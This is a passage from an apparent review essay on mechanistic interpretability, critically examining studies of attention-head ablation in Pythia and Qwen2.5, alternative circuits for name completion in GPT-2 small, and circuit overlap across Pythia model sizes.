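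Changing the punctuation between options made no difference. The compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss when the labels were random capital letters, such as O, E, B and P. When the labels were the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla did badly and these heads did not seem to contribute. The heads therefore combine a partly general representation of list position with something specific to A, B, C and D.

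The researchers also could not fully explain why the two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller effects overall, though later layers may have compensated. They did not cover how the model works out which answer is right, so they had found only the last stage of a circuit in a 70-billion-parameter model and only partly understood that stage.

### Models whose heads share keys and values

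Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that how hard a model is to study depends more on the design of its attention layers than on its size. Size might matter because larger models spread each task over more heads. In Pythia, each head has its own keys and values (the values are the information it copies from the tokens it attends to). In Qwen2.5, groups of six or seven heads share one set of keys and values, so removing a set affects the whole group.

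Venkatesh removed heads in order of importance until a model lost 80% of its performance. The tasks were name completion, continuing a repeated random sequence, and recalling facts that every tested model in the family knew.

| Model | Name completion | Repeated sequence | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | – | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
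| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Pythia-160M could not continue the sequences, so it has no meaningful result for that task. The other rows show a clear difference between the families and no consistent effect of size, although the numbers are less comparable than they look.

If each removal in Qwen2.5 disables a shared set, as Venkatesh's explanation implies, it takes out a larger part of the model than a removal in Pythia does. Qwen2.5-1.5B has two shared sets in each of 28 layers, or 56 in total, while Pythia-1.4B has 384 separate heads. As shares, the results for these two models are:

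| Task | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| Repeated sequence | 5.7% | up to 10.7% |
| Factual recall | 13.0% | 1.8% |

By this measure, the Qwen model is more concentrated only on factual recall.

That exception has another possible explanation. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, the critical head for factual recall is in the first layer, as is the critical head for name completion. Every later layer builds on the first, so removing a first-layer head may damage the model's processing of any text, as removing a single early weight did in Llama-7B. Venkatesh found that removing random heads from the middle layers did no harm, which shows that the first-layer head is unusual but not that it is specific to these tasks. A better check would be to remove that head and measure the model's loss on ordinary text.

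The text also conflicts with the results table for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The table and one passage give one removal for factual recall, but another passage says the model needs eight. This matters because Venkatesh describes a sudden change between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, after which a single head becomes a bottleneck. If the smallest model also needs only one removal, the counts show no such change. A separate test gives the claim some support, since removing all attention in the first layer cut accuracy by 36% in the smallest model and by more than 90% in the other two.

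For Pythia, the choice of facts mattered more than the size of the model. Pythia-6.9B needed 93 removals on the 84 facts that all three Pythia models got right, but only 4 on the 357 facts that it got right. The Pythia models also barely completed names in this experiment. Their average lead for the right name was 0.29 to 0.55 logits, compared with about 4 in the work by Gupta and colleagues, and it doesn't take much to remove 80% of such a small lead.

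Finally, the families also differ in their training text, their training methods and, for factual recall, the style of prompt Venkatesh gave them. Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the effect of attention design would require matched models trained with and without shared keys and values. Until someone makes that comparison, the results are a good reason to record attention design when comparing model sizes, but not evidence that the design makes large models easier to understand.

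### Several circuits for one task

These comparisons become more complicated if one model contains several circuits for the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 small for a circuit that completes names, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. They tested each circuit by setting every connection outside it to zero.

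The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both produced the right name every time. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections in either. Since the model has about 32,500 possible connections, two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Without the penalty, circuits from different random starts shared 18.5%. Across twenty searches with the penalty, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

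The circuits look more alike when compared by component. They shared 64% of the heads and neuron layers that appeared in either circuit. But each circuit included about 70% of the model's components, so two random selections of that size would have shared about 54%. A large overlap in components is therefore weak evidence that two circuits work in the same way.

Chen and colleagues distinguish these circuits from the backup heads involved in self-repair, arguing that the alternative circuits are already active in the intact model. But when they removed all of the first circuit's connections, accuracy fell to 46%, about the level of guessing, which makes me less confident that the circuits are independent.

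That removal left 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections in place. Either the 96 shared connections are essential, or the rest of the model interferes with what remains of the second circuit.

The smallest circuit they found has three connections, running from the input to the first neuron layer, then to a single head in the eleventh layer, then to the output. On its own, this path produced the right name 87% of the time. McDougall and colleagues had studied the same head, which lowers the scores of words already in the text. With everything else set to zero, the head has no information about where to attend, so it may simply lower the score of every word in the text. The wrong name appears twice and the right name once, so the wrong name would end up with the lower score. If so, the circuit gets the right answer by a shortcut that contributes little to the intact model's answer,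 which means a circuit can reproduce a behaviour without describing how the model produces it.

Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that different circuits must exist. A large model has so many possible circuits that some pairs must produce almost the same scores, and if the right answer leads by a wide enough margin, both circuits will give it. The proof works only if there are more possible circuits than distinguishable sets of scores. There are about 10^1,900 ways to choose 1,000 of 32,500 connections, but a test with 1,000 prompts, two scores per prompt and ten distinguishable values per score has 10^2,000 possible results. The proof doesn't apply in that case, so the experiments are the stronger evidence.

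### Different wiring, same computation

Two circuits can have different connections and still carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for the task of continuing a repeated sequence of random words. They varied how common the words were and ran three extractions for each condition. The fourth column gives the number of connections kept, calculated from the shares they report.

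| Model | Connections in the model | Share kept | Number kept | Overlap between repeat extractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 1,324 | 30.9% | 410 | 79.5% |
| 160M | 11,467 | 12.3% | 1,410 | 58.9% |
| 410M | 80,581 | 4.4% | 3,550 | 44.6% |
| 1B | 10,009 | 9.1% | 910 | 47.8% |
| 1.4B | 80,581 | 2.8% | 2,260 | 38.5% |

The models seem to process rare and common words in similar ways. Circuits for rare words were slightly larger in all but the smallest model, but connections that appeared only in the circuit for one kind of word improved performance on the other kinds almost as much as on that one. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. When the researchers replaced a model's internal activity on one sequence with its activity on a sequence of rarer or more common words, the output followed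 the replacement at least 94% of the time.

Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the extraction method picks one of many interchangeable sets of connections. It removes connections one by one, and if two can do the same job, a small difference in the data can determine which stays. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to use two separate rules, and the tests distinguished the two. The tests would miss a difference that lay within a component or depended on a token's position.

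### Comparing circuits between sizes

Repeat extractions from the 1.4B model shared only 38.5% of their connections, even though the task and the kind of words were the same. Low overlap between circuits from two models is therefore weak evidence that the models work differently, and researchers first need to know how much circuits from the same model overlap. Some of the decline in overlap with size is expected by chance, since random sets containing 31% of a model's connections would overlap by about 18%, while sets containing 2.8% would overlap by 1.4%.

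The number of connections in a circuit is also a poor basis for comparison, because it depends on the model's architecture and the search settings as well as its parameter count. The 410M and 1.4B models have the same number of heads and layers, yet the larger model's circuit was about a third smaller. The researchers had used a looser threshold for the larger model, and moving to the next threshold up or down changed the size of a circuit by a factor of two to three. The 1B model has fewer heads and layers than the other two, and its circuit was smaller than theirs.

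Counting components instead of connections can hide the problem, because a list of important heads can look like a nearly complete explanation even when it leaves out most of the relevant connections. In the 1.4B model, the connections common to all five conditions gave an accuracy of only about 12%. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection from the same components, accuracy rose to about 97%.

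The claim that small and large Pythia models share an algorithm for completing names is better supported, because Tigges and colleagues tested the steps of the algorithm and did not require the same connections. Their results therefore support a shared way of completing names, but not the same circuit. A stricter test would use the algorithm found in a small model to predict how a larger one responds to unfamiliar prompts, much as Lieberum and colleagues did when they changed the answer labels within a single model.
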